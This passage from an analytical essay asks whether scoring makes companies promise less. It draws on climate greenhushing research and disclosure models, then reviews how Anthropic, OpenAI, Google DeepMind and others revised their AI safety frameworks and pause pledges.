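Companies were reporting climate targets more than a decade before any AI company published a safety framework, so there is a longer record of how companies react to critics on climate. Some now say little about their targets or their climate work. If they are quiet because they fear criticism for falling short, climate disclosure may already be an example of premise 3, that companies respond to scoring by promising less or more vaguely.

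### Silent green and silent brown

Greenhushing is the reverse of greenwashing. A greenwashing company makes itself sound greener than it is, and a greenhushing company does more than it lets on. Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2016), in *Greenhushing*, sort companies by how well they perform and how much they say about it:

| | Bad environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
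| Says a lot | Greenwashing | Vocal green |
| Says little | Silent brown | Greenhushing |

A "silent brown" company has dirty operations and no climate target, and says nothing about either. From outside, it can look the same as a greenhushing company.

It also matters what a company is quiet about. A hotel might insulate its roof without telling its guests, and a manufacturer might have an internal plan to halve its emissions. Neither leaves a rater anything to grade, and the plan isn't a commitment in the sense used here because nobody outside the company can check it. Another manufacturer might list its target in a public register but leave it out of its advertising. That target is a commitment, and a rater who looks in the register can hold the company to it.

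Font and colleagues carried out one of the first studies of greenhushing, on 31 small tourism businesses in the Peak District, a national park in England. Each business had gone through an audit for an environmental certificate. The researchers compared the practices recorded in the audits with what the businesses told customers on their websites. The websites mentioned only 30% of the practices, and just one website mentioned climate change.

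The owners mostly worried about their guests' enjoyment. People on holiday don't want to feel guilty, so a restaurant might advertise local food as coming from a source guests can trust, without mentioning that it travelled fewer miles. According to Travindy's *Greenhushing* (2016), a summary of the study for the tourism trade, owners were afraid of sounding preachy, and few felt able to write persuasively about sustainability. They responded well when the researchers showed them more creative ways to do it.

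This is good evidence that greenhushing exists, because the researchers didn't have to rely on the owners' accounts of what they were doing. But it covers a few dozen small businesses in one place, and only one of the motives resembles premise 3. Font and colleagues thought silence also protected the businesses from cynical customers who might see their claims as hypocritical.

### Why silence shouldn't last

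The unraveling result in economics is an argument that a company with good news shouldn't stay silent for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose five companies have cut their emissions by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each knows its own figure and can prove it for free. Investors prefer bigger cuts, and they know the five figures but not which company has which. If no company publishes its figure, investors will assume that each made the average cut of 30%.

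The companies at 40% and 50% can do better than that by publishing. The three still silent average 20%, so the company at 30% publishes too. The last two average 15%, so the company at 20% publishes. Only the company at 10% has nothing to gain, and investors can work out its figure anyway because it is the only one left.

The argument needs several things to be true:

- The company knows how well it is doing, and outsiders know that it knows.
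- Publishing costs nothing, and nobody attacks the company for it.
- Outsiders can verify what the company publishes, so it can leave things out but can't lie.
- Outsiders notice silence and assume the worst.
- Everyone whose opinion matters to the company wants the same thing.

Greenhushing is possible when at least one of these fails. For the Peak District businesses, the last one failed because auditors want to hear about carbon and guests may not. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* describes a similar pattern in research by Thomas Lyon, who studies how companies report their environmental records. Growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate, and Lyon concluded that companies tailor what they say to whoever is watching them most closely.

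The unraveling result is also about facts a company can prove, while a target is a promise. A company can prove today that it cut its emissions by 40% last year, but not that it will cut them by 40% by 2035, and a company with no intention of doing so can publish the same target. If outsiders assume the worst about companies without targets, more companies will set them, but some of those targets will be insincere.

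### When punishing half-truths makes a company say less

Activists' attacks on companies that publicize good results and hide bad ones should make companies more honest, but could also make some of them say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, built a model to work out which companies would respond in each way.

Activists seemed angrier at companies that claimed to be green than at companies that never had. At the Johannesburg Earth Summit in 2002, activists gave BP a mock award for greenwash because its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign played up renewable energy and left out its oil exploration. Exxon, one of the loudest corporate skeptics about climate change, attracted less attention.

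The model has an activist, investors and a company with two projects. Each project has probability r of turning out well and adding u to the company's value. Otherwise it turns out badly and adds a smaller amount, d. The manager learns each result early with probability θ, and can publish or withhold it but can't lie about it. The manager wants investors to value the company as highly as possible. Investors value it at their best estimate, given what it published and what a company like it would probably hide.

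The activist always investigates a company that publishes one good result and says nothing about its other project. If the company hid a bad result, the activist proves it with probability α and imposes a penalty P, for example through a boycott, so the expected penalty is αP.

A manager who knows only good results will publish them, and one who knows only bad results will say nothing. The penalty matters when the manager knows that one project went well and the other badly. The manager can then publish both results, only the good one, or neither.

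This example uses invented numbers. A good result is worth $10 million and a bad one nothing, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result early. A strong company's projects turn out well 80% of the time, and a weak company's 30%. The activist has a 30% chance of catching a company that hides a bad result and can cost it $20 million, so the expected penalty is $6 million. The table uses the model's formulas to calculate each company's expected value in millions of dollars, after any penalty.

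| What the manager publishes | Strong company, no penalty | Strong company, $6m penalty | Weak company, no penalty | Weak company, $6m penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Only the good result | **16.7** | 12 | **11.8** | 7 |
| Nothing | 13.3 | **12.7** | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Without a penalty, both companies publish the good result and hide the bad one. When the activist imposes the penalty, the weak company publishes both results, but the strong company publishes neither.

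The difference comes from what investors assume about silence. When the strong company says nothing, the most likely explanation is that its manager hasn't learned either result yet, and investors still expect both projects to go well. When the weak company says nothing, its manager is probably hiding a failure. So the weak company needs to prove it had a success, even if it has to admit a failure as well.

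In this example, an expected penalty of more than about $5.3 million is enough to keep the strong company silent every time. That is roughly half the difference between a good result and a bad one. When the expected penalty is between about $3.3 million and $5.3 million, the company sometimes publishes only the good result and sometimes says nothing.

If the expected penalty is at least as large as the whole difference, no company publishes a half-truth. Lyon and Maxwell show that a company with mixed results then stays silent if r, the chance that a project succeeds, is greater than 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that the company learns each result early. If θ is 50%, companies with mixed results stay silent when their projects succeed more than 67% of the time. If θ is 90%, the success rate has to be above 91%. A well-informed company finds it harder to stay silent because investors don't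 believe that it has nothing to report. As θ approaches 1, companies with mixed results publish everything, which is what the unraveling result predicts.

Lyon and Maxwell therefore recommend encouraging companies to adopt formal systems for monitoring their environmental impact. Even if such a system did not directly help the environment, it would make ignorance a less believable excuse. Companies in the model have no reason to adopt one voluntarily, because it would weaken that excuse.

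The model supports part of the argument about AI scorecards. It shows that rational companies can respond to criticism by saying less, and that the better ones may be the first to do so. But the activist in the model punishes companies for hiding bad results, while adherence scoring punishes them for breaking promises. The activist also never investigates a silent company, which Lyon and Maxwell assume because it seemed to match how activists behaved. The model therefore doesn't show whether a rater who also penalized silence would have the same problem.

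The projects' results are also fixed before anyone publishes anything, so a company can't respond to the activist by running its projects better, which is the main thing people hope criticism will achieve.

The evidence Lyon and Maxwell cite mostly supports the other half of their prediction, that pressure makes companies with poor prospects say more. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. Companies in polluting industries were also more likely than others to disclose their emissions after shareholders filed resolutions against them. Neither finding shows a clean company disclosing less.

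### What companies say about their own silence

Most of the figures on greenhushing in the press come from South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy that also develops carbon offsets. South Pole's *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022) reports a survey of 1,220 organizations, nearly all with more than 1,000 employees and all with someone in charge of social responsibility. Of these organizations, 72% said they had set or committed to a science-based target, meaning one that matches what climate scientists say is necessary. About a third of those with a target, or 23% of all respondents, said they didn't plan to publicize it.

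These companies may have been less secretive than they sound. The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves the targets, publishes them on its website as part of the process. A target that has gone through that process is still a commitment anyone can look up, even if the company never mentions it again.

Some respondents may not have had an approved target. In the oil and gas industry, 82% claimed that science-based targets supported their net zero goals, although the initiative was refusing most of the industry's companies. South Pole itself suggested that these respondents might be using unapproved targets, misunderstanding what a science-based target was, or claiming to have one to help their brand.

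South Pole also didn't know why companies were keeping quiet, and only some of the explanations it suggested involve critics. Companies might fear criticism, doubt that they can meet their targets, or lack people who can explain them. They might also think such targets have become too ordinary to boast about, or prefer to promise less and deliver more.

The next survey, of 1,400 companies in 2023, led to the claim that greenhushing was "the new normal", but how common it was depends on what you count. South Pole's *Destination Zero* (2024) reported that 58% of companies were reducing their climate communications, while Grist, a climate news site, reported a figure of 70% for greenhushing from the same survey. Only 18% said they didn't plan to publicize their science-based targets at all. That was down from 23% the year before, though South Pole may have calculated the two percentages differently.

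This time South Pole asked for reasons. Grist reported that well over half of the companies that admitted to greenhushing blamed changing regulations. Environmental service companies and oil companies both named scrutiny from investors, customers and the media as a main reason. France, which has laws against greenwashing, had the highest rate at 82%.

Environmental service companies were also more likely to report greenhushing than oil and gas companies (88% versus 72%). Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts a difference in this direction, since people already expect environmental companies to be green. The model also predicts that pressure will make companies with poor prospects say more, but most of the oil and gas companies reported greenhushing.

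All these figures depend on companies describing themselves accurately, and companies may like to say they are doing more good than anyone knows. South Pole has an interest too, since it sells climate services and companies may pay less for them if they are afraid to publicize the results. Its 2024 report argues that the level of scrutiny needs to "strike the right balance". South Pole's figures could still be accurate, but they are weak evidence that criticism is causing the silence.

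### What the records show

Company records are more reliable than surveys, because researchers can compare what a company did with what it published. Lyon and Maxwell describe a study of American electricity companies, some of which joined a voluntary government program for reporting cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. From 1995 to 2003, the companies in the program reported cuts, but their total emissions rose. They could do this because the program let them report only their successful projects. Companies outside the program reduced their emissions over the same period.

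The companies that reported cuts did worse than the ones that reported nothing to the program. A rater who took silence as a sign of bad conduct would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. But the study doesn't show that anyone was greenhushing, since a company might have stayed out to avoid the paperwork.

Some companies keep quiet even about environmental certifications they have earned. Carlos and Lewis (2018) describe companies that don't publicize theirs to avoid looking hypocritical, which fits the experiments on how people judge hypocrites. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* reports that many Australian companies certified as carbon neutral don't advertise it. In both cases a third party had approved the companies, so it is harder to explain their silence by saying they had nothing to publicize.

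Public climate targets are still common. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34% of the much broader Russell 3000. CleanTechnica's *Greenhushing* (2025) reports that more than 4,000 companies disclosed targets in 2024 to CDP, which collects companies' environmental data, a ninefold increase in five years. It also found that 37% of companies were raising their ambitions and 16% were lowering them.

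These numbers fit the view that companies are talking less about targets they still have, but not the view that they have stopped making commitments. If a company stops advertising its target but keeps reporting it to CDP, a rater still has almost everything it needs, and premise 3 requires companies to promise less, not just to advertise less.

### Less talk, or less greenwashing?

The NewClimate Institute, a research group that evaluates corporate climate plans, doubts that greenhushing is a trend. Its paper *Greenhushing* objects that nobody independently checked the answers to South Pole's surveys and that the term has no agreed definition. The institute had analyzed more than 70 corporate climate strategies since 2022 and found no sign that companies were retreating from clear, well-supported communication.

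It found companies dropping claims they should never have made. Danone, for example, stopped calling individual brands such as Evian carbon neutral. It also promised to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030, which is much easier to check. A company that did this could truthfully say in a survey that it was reducing its climate communications, even though its promises had become clearer.

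NewClimate also found that targets were becoming more ambitious. Among the companies it assessed, the median emissions cut promised by 2030, including emissions from suppliers and customers, rose from 15% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. If critics were scaring these companies into promising less, you would expect that figure to have fallen.

This is a strong objection to using South Pole's figures as evidence that criticism is making companies worse, but it is less convincing as evidence that greenhushing doesn't happen. NewClimate examined a small group of major companies, which attract attention whatever they do, and read their published strategies. It could therefore detect a company making its strategy vaguer, but not one that had never mentioned its best work, so it would have missed most of what Font and colleagues found in the Peak District.

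The laws that companies blame for their silence can also suppress either false claims or true ones. They are meant to deter false claims, which a company might delete because it could be sued over them, but a company might also delete a true claim because it isn't sure what evidence a court would accept. South Pole suspects that some French companies have stopped talking about their targets because of this uncertainty. American deception law gives companies the same reason to stay quiet.

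Politics is another possible cause. *'Greenhushing'* (Wendling, 2025) describes how an alliance of banks committed to cutting emissions lost some of its biggest members just before Donald Trump took office. A few months later the alliance abandoned its most ambitious goal, a pledge to limit global warming to 1.5°C. The alliance was weakening its commitments rather than greenhushing, and the timing suggests at least some of the banks were worried about politicians who disliked the pledge.

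Companies that fear political attacks have a reason to hide their climate targets even if they are certain to meet them, because the critics object to the targets themselves. Under adherence scoring, a company could avoid the penalty by keeping its promises. So if politics explains most of the recent silence, we can learn little from it about how AI companies would respond to being scored on their promises.

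But politics doesn't explain the 2023 survey very well. American companies were the second least likely of the 12 countries to report greenhushing, despite a conservative campaign against investing based on environmental and social standards. Grist suggests that this campaign mattered more to asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which had removed references to sustainability goals from their websites. Politics is a better explanation for 2025, when American policy had changed.

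### Missing a target usually costs nothing

If companies hide their targets because they fear missing them, we would expect missing one to do them significant harm. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tested this with 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. The study used long-term targets covering at least 80% of a company's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought.

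| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the final results | 320 | 30.7% |

The third group of companies kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning targets they hadn't yet met. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives Finnair, the Finnish airline, as an example. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements left out its old target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

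Of the companies whose targets disappeared and whose results could be calculated from their published emissions, 63% would have missed their targets. If that held for all 320, about 28% of the companies in the study would have missed their targets, compared with the 8.5% that reported missing them. But the companies whose targets disappeared had cut emissions by about as much as those that met their targets, and some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. A target may therefore disappear because the company is hiding a failure to meet it, or because the company revised it without explaining why.

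The 88 companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. Jiang and colleagues compared them with companies that met their targets and found no significant difference in share prices, the tone of environmental news coverage, shareholder proposals on the environment, or environmental ratings from two agencies. Only three of the 88 got press coverage for missing their targets, and none of the companies whose targets disappeared got any.

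Companies did benefit from setting targets, however. After they announced their 2020 targets, their news coverage became more positive and their environmental scores rose. Ratings like these encourage companies to announce targets whether or not they can meet them. Companies that set targets in later years also tended to have worse environmental performance, which could mean that some had noticed there was no penalty for failing. NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* also criticizes the system for rewarding ambition over action.

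This is nearly the opposite of premise 2, as with the AI scorecard that graded only the text of frameworks. The one significant penalty in the scores fell on companies that had missed unambitious targets, not on those that had missed ambitious ones, as someone worried about punishing ambition would expect. With so many comparisons, though, that penalty could easily be a coincidence.

The three companies that did get press coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, are better evidence for the worry. All three had admitted in their own sustainability reports that they had missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues found reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 companies admitted the failure. Journalists covered three of those 26 and none of the other 52. After articles with the failures in their headlines, FedEx's shares did about 4% worse than expected over roughly two weeks,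 and Kraft Heinz's about 6% worse. Both companies also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year.

Share prices can fall for many reasons, so those percentages from two companies are weak evidence. But Jiang and colleagues reasonably warn, based on these cases, that companies that are open about failing may end up punished more than those that hide it. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a company that admits to a breach raises its r, the chance that outsiders will record the breach.

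The findings on pressure were also mixed. Targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries that required environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. But targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and at companies that got more coverage for their emissions, and those companies were also more likely to meet their targets. None of these comparisons shows cause and effect, because countries and companies differ in many other ways.

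The study has other limits. Companies reported their own progress, the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, and companies that set these targets already had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. It also can't rule out a small penalty, since only 88 companies reported missing a target.

If missing a target brings so little penalty, it is hard to see why companies would hide theirs. They may overestimate the risk, or remember the few companies that made headlines. They may also worry more about being sued over their current claims than about missing a target in ten years. And scrutiny may have increased since 2020. One marketer told Marketing Dive, a trade publication, that brands are talking less about sustainability and "getting rewarded for it", because they face less scrutiny. That is only one person's impression, but many executives may share it, and a company's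 decision depends on the penalty it expects rather than the one researchers can measure.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies are most comparable to companies with climate targets in their motives for keeping quiet. They too have to satisfy investors, customers, regulators and critics who want different things, and describing their own work can expose them to legal risk. A company might therefore prefer not to publicize a difficult safety test, even if its safety team is proud of it.

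Thousands of companies have climate targets, and 320 of them could drop a target without drawing a single article. Only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, and groups such as METR and the Midas Project read each version. When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, both reviewers and reporters noticed. So an AI company that quietly drops a promise is much more likely to be caught than Finnair was.

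This could strengthen the argument that scoring penalizes companies for making promises, because broken or weakened promises attract attention that they rarely get in climate reporting. But it also makes silence easier to notice. The AI Safety Index also grades silent developers, and giving them low marks is close to assuming the worst about them, as the unraveling result requires. Nobody can grade thousands of manufacturers as thoroughly.

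AI companies also have better reasons for silence than companies with climate targets. Publishing emissions rarely endangers anyone, but an AI company that explained exactly how it protects its model weights could help a thief. Outsiders therefore shouldn't always assume the worst when it withholds those details.

Climate raters can also measure emissions in tonnes. They argue about offsets and how to count suppliers' emissions, but they can calculate whether a company cut its own emissions by the 30% it promised. Jiang and colleagues could do this even for targets that companies had stopped mentioning. OpenAI's promise to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk has no such unit, so an AI company can often protect itself with vague wording instead of silence.

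The biggest difference may be in how much outsiders know about the work that companies don't publicize. In the Peak District, auditors had confirmed that businesses did more than they told their guests. In South Pole's 2023 survey, 76% of companies said they had increased their net zero budgets, but nobody checked. If a company keeps cutting its emissions but stops talking about it, other companies can't learn from it and may feel less pressure to follow, but the atmosphere still benefits.

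Similarly, if an AI company kept testing its models carefully but stopped promising to, outsiders would lose information and the models would be as safe as before. But outsiders usually have no audit or equivalent of an emissions figure with which to check whether the testing continued. They had the same problem when the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing.

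## Whether AI companies have cut or blurred their commitments in response

Some AI companies have weakened their safety promises since 2025. Premise 3 is the narrower claim that companies promise less partly because they expect to look bad when someone checks their conduct. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote on February 24, 2026. Both Anthropic and the employee who led the rewrite have explained the reasons at length.

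### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Once a model was capable enough to need the next level, Anthropic had to put that level's protections in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

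Version 3.0 drops this implied promise. For each dangerous ability, Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, next to a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help a team of experts create a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves could cause a catastrophe with it. This would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND that is meant to stop governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers on the threat.

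Anthropic still says it will pause, but under narrower conditions. It will delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, no competitor will soon have one, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying if it loses its lead. It says it will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. Version 3.0 counts a model as highly capable only if it could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, which is a high bar. Outsiders would struggle to check these conditions, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to check them itself.

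Anthropic kept its protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept an official in charge of the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its main procedures.

The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks. The reports must also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

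Some of these non-binding goals are specific. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, a system at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it did so on October 6, 2026. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but a goal with a date and a benchmark is easier to check than a binding promise to make a "strong argument".

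Overall, Anthropic now promises more about what it will publish and less about when it will stop. A company that mainly wanted to avoid recorded breaches would probably have done the opposite, because anyone can see whether a report is late.

### The employee who led the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the next month. His public account gives his own views, not the company's, and he has an interest in defending a change he led. But he also makes points that are unflattering to Anthropic, such as that it is responsible for people thinking its pause commitment was firmer than it was.

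Karnofsky always saw the first policy as an early version that Anthropic would improve. He was frustrated that many people treated it as sacred and saw any loosening as dishonorable. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had shared that view.

This is unusually direct support for premise 3, because someone who has helped write these policies says he would have asked for less if he had expected blame. But he means blame for revising a promise, not for breaking one, and he doesn't mention scorecards. His claim is also hypothetical, and he made it while asking critics to judge revisions more gently.

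According to Karnofsky, Anthropic wanted outsiders to review its Risk Reports as soon as possible and was already arranging a review of its first one. But it committed to such reviews only for highly capable models whose public reports leave out important information. He explains that Anthropic had little experience with these reviews and might not find a suitable reviewer, so it was less likely to regret a later commitment. Anthropic therefore planned to do more than it promised because it didn't want to be bound by a promise it might regret. That is close to what premise 3 predicts, although the regret could be about bad reviews as much as bad publicity.

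Karnofsky also describes a problem with strict conditional promises. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down, which could have seriously damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

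The company was getting close to one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't do this, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to making such a case.

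Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The company had therefore done much of the required work before it had to when it removed the requirement.

### Revision or broken promise?

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, a research institute, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't protect a dangerous model in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use an exception to get out of it, or drop the promise openly and offer something else. The second option would tempt Anthropic to argue that its model added little to the overall risk. They prefer the third.

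The exception had been in the policy from the start. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise to pause was already conditional, but most of the policy was worded as if it were unconditional.

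Critics object to this gap between the exception and the overall impression. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* says Anthropic employees told him the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that the company would follow it only if others adopted similar policies. He considers these very different. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else would make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

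By the definitions used here, Anthropic weakened its pledge but didn't breach it. The policy allowed changes, and Anthropic said it hadn't yet faced the situation it was worried about, in which it would have to pause while others continued. But people who took a job at Anthropic or publicly defended it because of the pledge relied on the pledge just as much as if it had contained no exception. They can reasonably feel let down, and an adherence score that checks only the current text would miss the weakening.

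Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its competitors. For example, it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. These promises would have been relatively easy to keep, so competition doesn't fully explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

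### Smaller cuts before the big one

The 2026 rewrite got most of the attention, but Anthropic had been loosening parts of the policy since 2024, usually while adding something else. The table lists the main changes from Anthropic's changelog.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter or new |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of three; general testing rules instead of some numerical ones | A threshold for AI research ability; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
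| 2.1 (March 2025) | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing significant |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No implied promise to pause; strongest security measures become recommendations | Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Nothing significant | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
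| 3.4 (July 2026) | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | A duty to disclose when it removes material from a public report |

The October 2024 revision comes closest to the sequence premise 3 describes, in which a company makes a specific promise, breaks it, and then promises less. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It then extended the allowed interval from three months to six. It had also promised to test with a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model wouldn't reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. In one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish that buffer, and the new policy replaced the sixfold figure with an informal estimate.

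Anthropic gave sensible reasons for both changes. It said teams on a three-month schedule were rushing their tests, and that nobody knew how to predict a sixfold buffer with confidence. A careful company might well have made the same changes without outside scrutiny.

Anthropic also discovered and published these failures itself. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better system for tracking whether it followed them. Outsiders can find fewer breaches of a more flexible policy, while better tracking makes breaches less likely to happen. Anthropic did not loosen a rule after every failure. When some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, it responded by tracking such gaps.

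The timing of the May 2025 revision is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, in the same month it first had to meet the standard. It argued that these insiders weren't central to the threats in question, because weapons misuse would more likely come from large numbers of people getting around the filters. Karnofsky says some people had thought the standard covered employees with authorized access to the weights, and he considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, Anthropic had promised something it couldn't deliver and realized this just before it had to meet the standard.

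### Four companies and their pause pledges

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. According to its reviewers, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The reviewers said only that Meta had also backslid.

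"Weakened" is a fairer word than "voided" for what OpenAI did to its commitment. OpenAI may have made a halt to development easier to avoid, but the evidence the institute gave its reviewers still lists one among the safeguards at the company's Critical threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own, although one reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for weakening frameworks across the industry. Only Meta's new framework, from April 2026, came after the rewrite. Anthropic may still have influenced the others earlier, since it broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024, six months before OpenAI published its current framework.

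Williams and Freund worry that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now copy its weaker promises without also copying the Risk Reports.

Companies can also blur a promise without dropping it, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in the 2025 revisions that lowered their SaferAI scores. We would expect changes like these if premise 3 is true. xAI's promise to have outside experts test its safeguards would have been expensive to keep and easy to check. A company could have wanted to soften it for either reason, and we can't tell which from the wording. xAI's earlier text was also a draft, and companies often tone down drafts before finalizing them.

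### Competing explanations

A company might weaken a promise for at least five reasons. Each predicts something different about which promises go and when.

| Possible cause | Promises most at risk | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that slow down releases | When rivals catch up or won't make the same promise |
| Infeasible promises | Those the company can't meet | As they fall due |
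| Legal exposure | Specific ones that a state could enforce | Around the time a law passes or takes effect |
| Public criticism | Those that would be embarrassing to break or revise | After an embarrassment, or when the company writes new promises |
| Scores | Those that cost marks when broken | Before a rater next checks them |

Competition would explain Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments well. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic cut the promise most likely to slow it down, and the version it kept applies mainly when slowing down wouldn't put it behind competitors. Competition would also explain OpenAI's competitor clause.

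Companies' statements about pausing in general follow the same pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

The evidence fits about as well with the explanation that Anthropic couldn't feasibly meet its commitments. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the protections ready by then unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models enough to have a similar effect. The company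 also says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels.

These two explanations are hard to separate. Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing until the security work was done, as the old policy implied. The promise was infeasible only if Anthropic also wanted to keep up with its rivals. Karnofsky says the main reason for the change was to fix flaws in the policy's design, but the flaw he describes is that the policy could have forced Anthropic to stop while others continued.

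Legal exposure explains less of the change. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a month before Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, and Anthropic now handles its legal duties in a separate document. Both facts are consistent with a legal motive. But Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025, and the rewrite added a six-month deadline for publishing Risk Reports, which a company trying to reduce its legal exposure would be unlikely to do.

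Pressure from the US government is another possible cause of the rewrite, but an unlikely one. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Those limits concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a different policy covers. Anthropic had also been preparing the rewrite internally for a year, though the dispute may have affected when the company announced it.

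Public criticism seems to have had mixed effects. Karnofsky expected the rewrite to upset people, and Anthropic published it anyway. He says revising the policy took a very long time and a lot of effort, so the prospect of criticism may have protected the pause pledge for a while. But he now favors making fewer commitments unless Anthropic understands well what they could require, partly because he has seen how hard they are to change. If critics punish every revision, companies may therefore keep their commitments longer but make less demanding ones.

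Of the possible causes of these cuts, scoring has the least evidence. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's account cites a scorecard as a reason for the change, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't claim to have caused a cut. The scorecards that existed would mostly have discouraged cuts. SaferAI deducts marks for vague wording, and the institute's reviewers harshly criticized the weakened pledges, although the grades barely moved.

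That doesn't rule out an effect of scoring. A company that expected to break its pause promise in two years could avoid a bad adherence score by dropping the promise now. But it would also drop the promise if it only wanted to avoid an infeasible commitment, so outsiders couldn't tell which motive it had.

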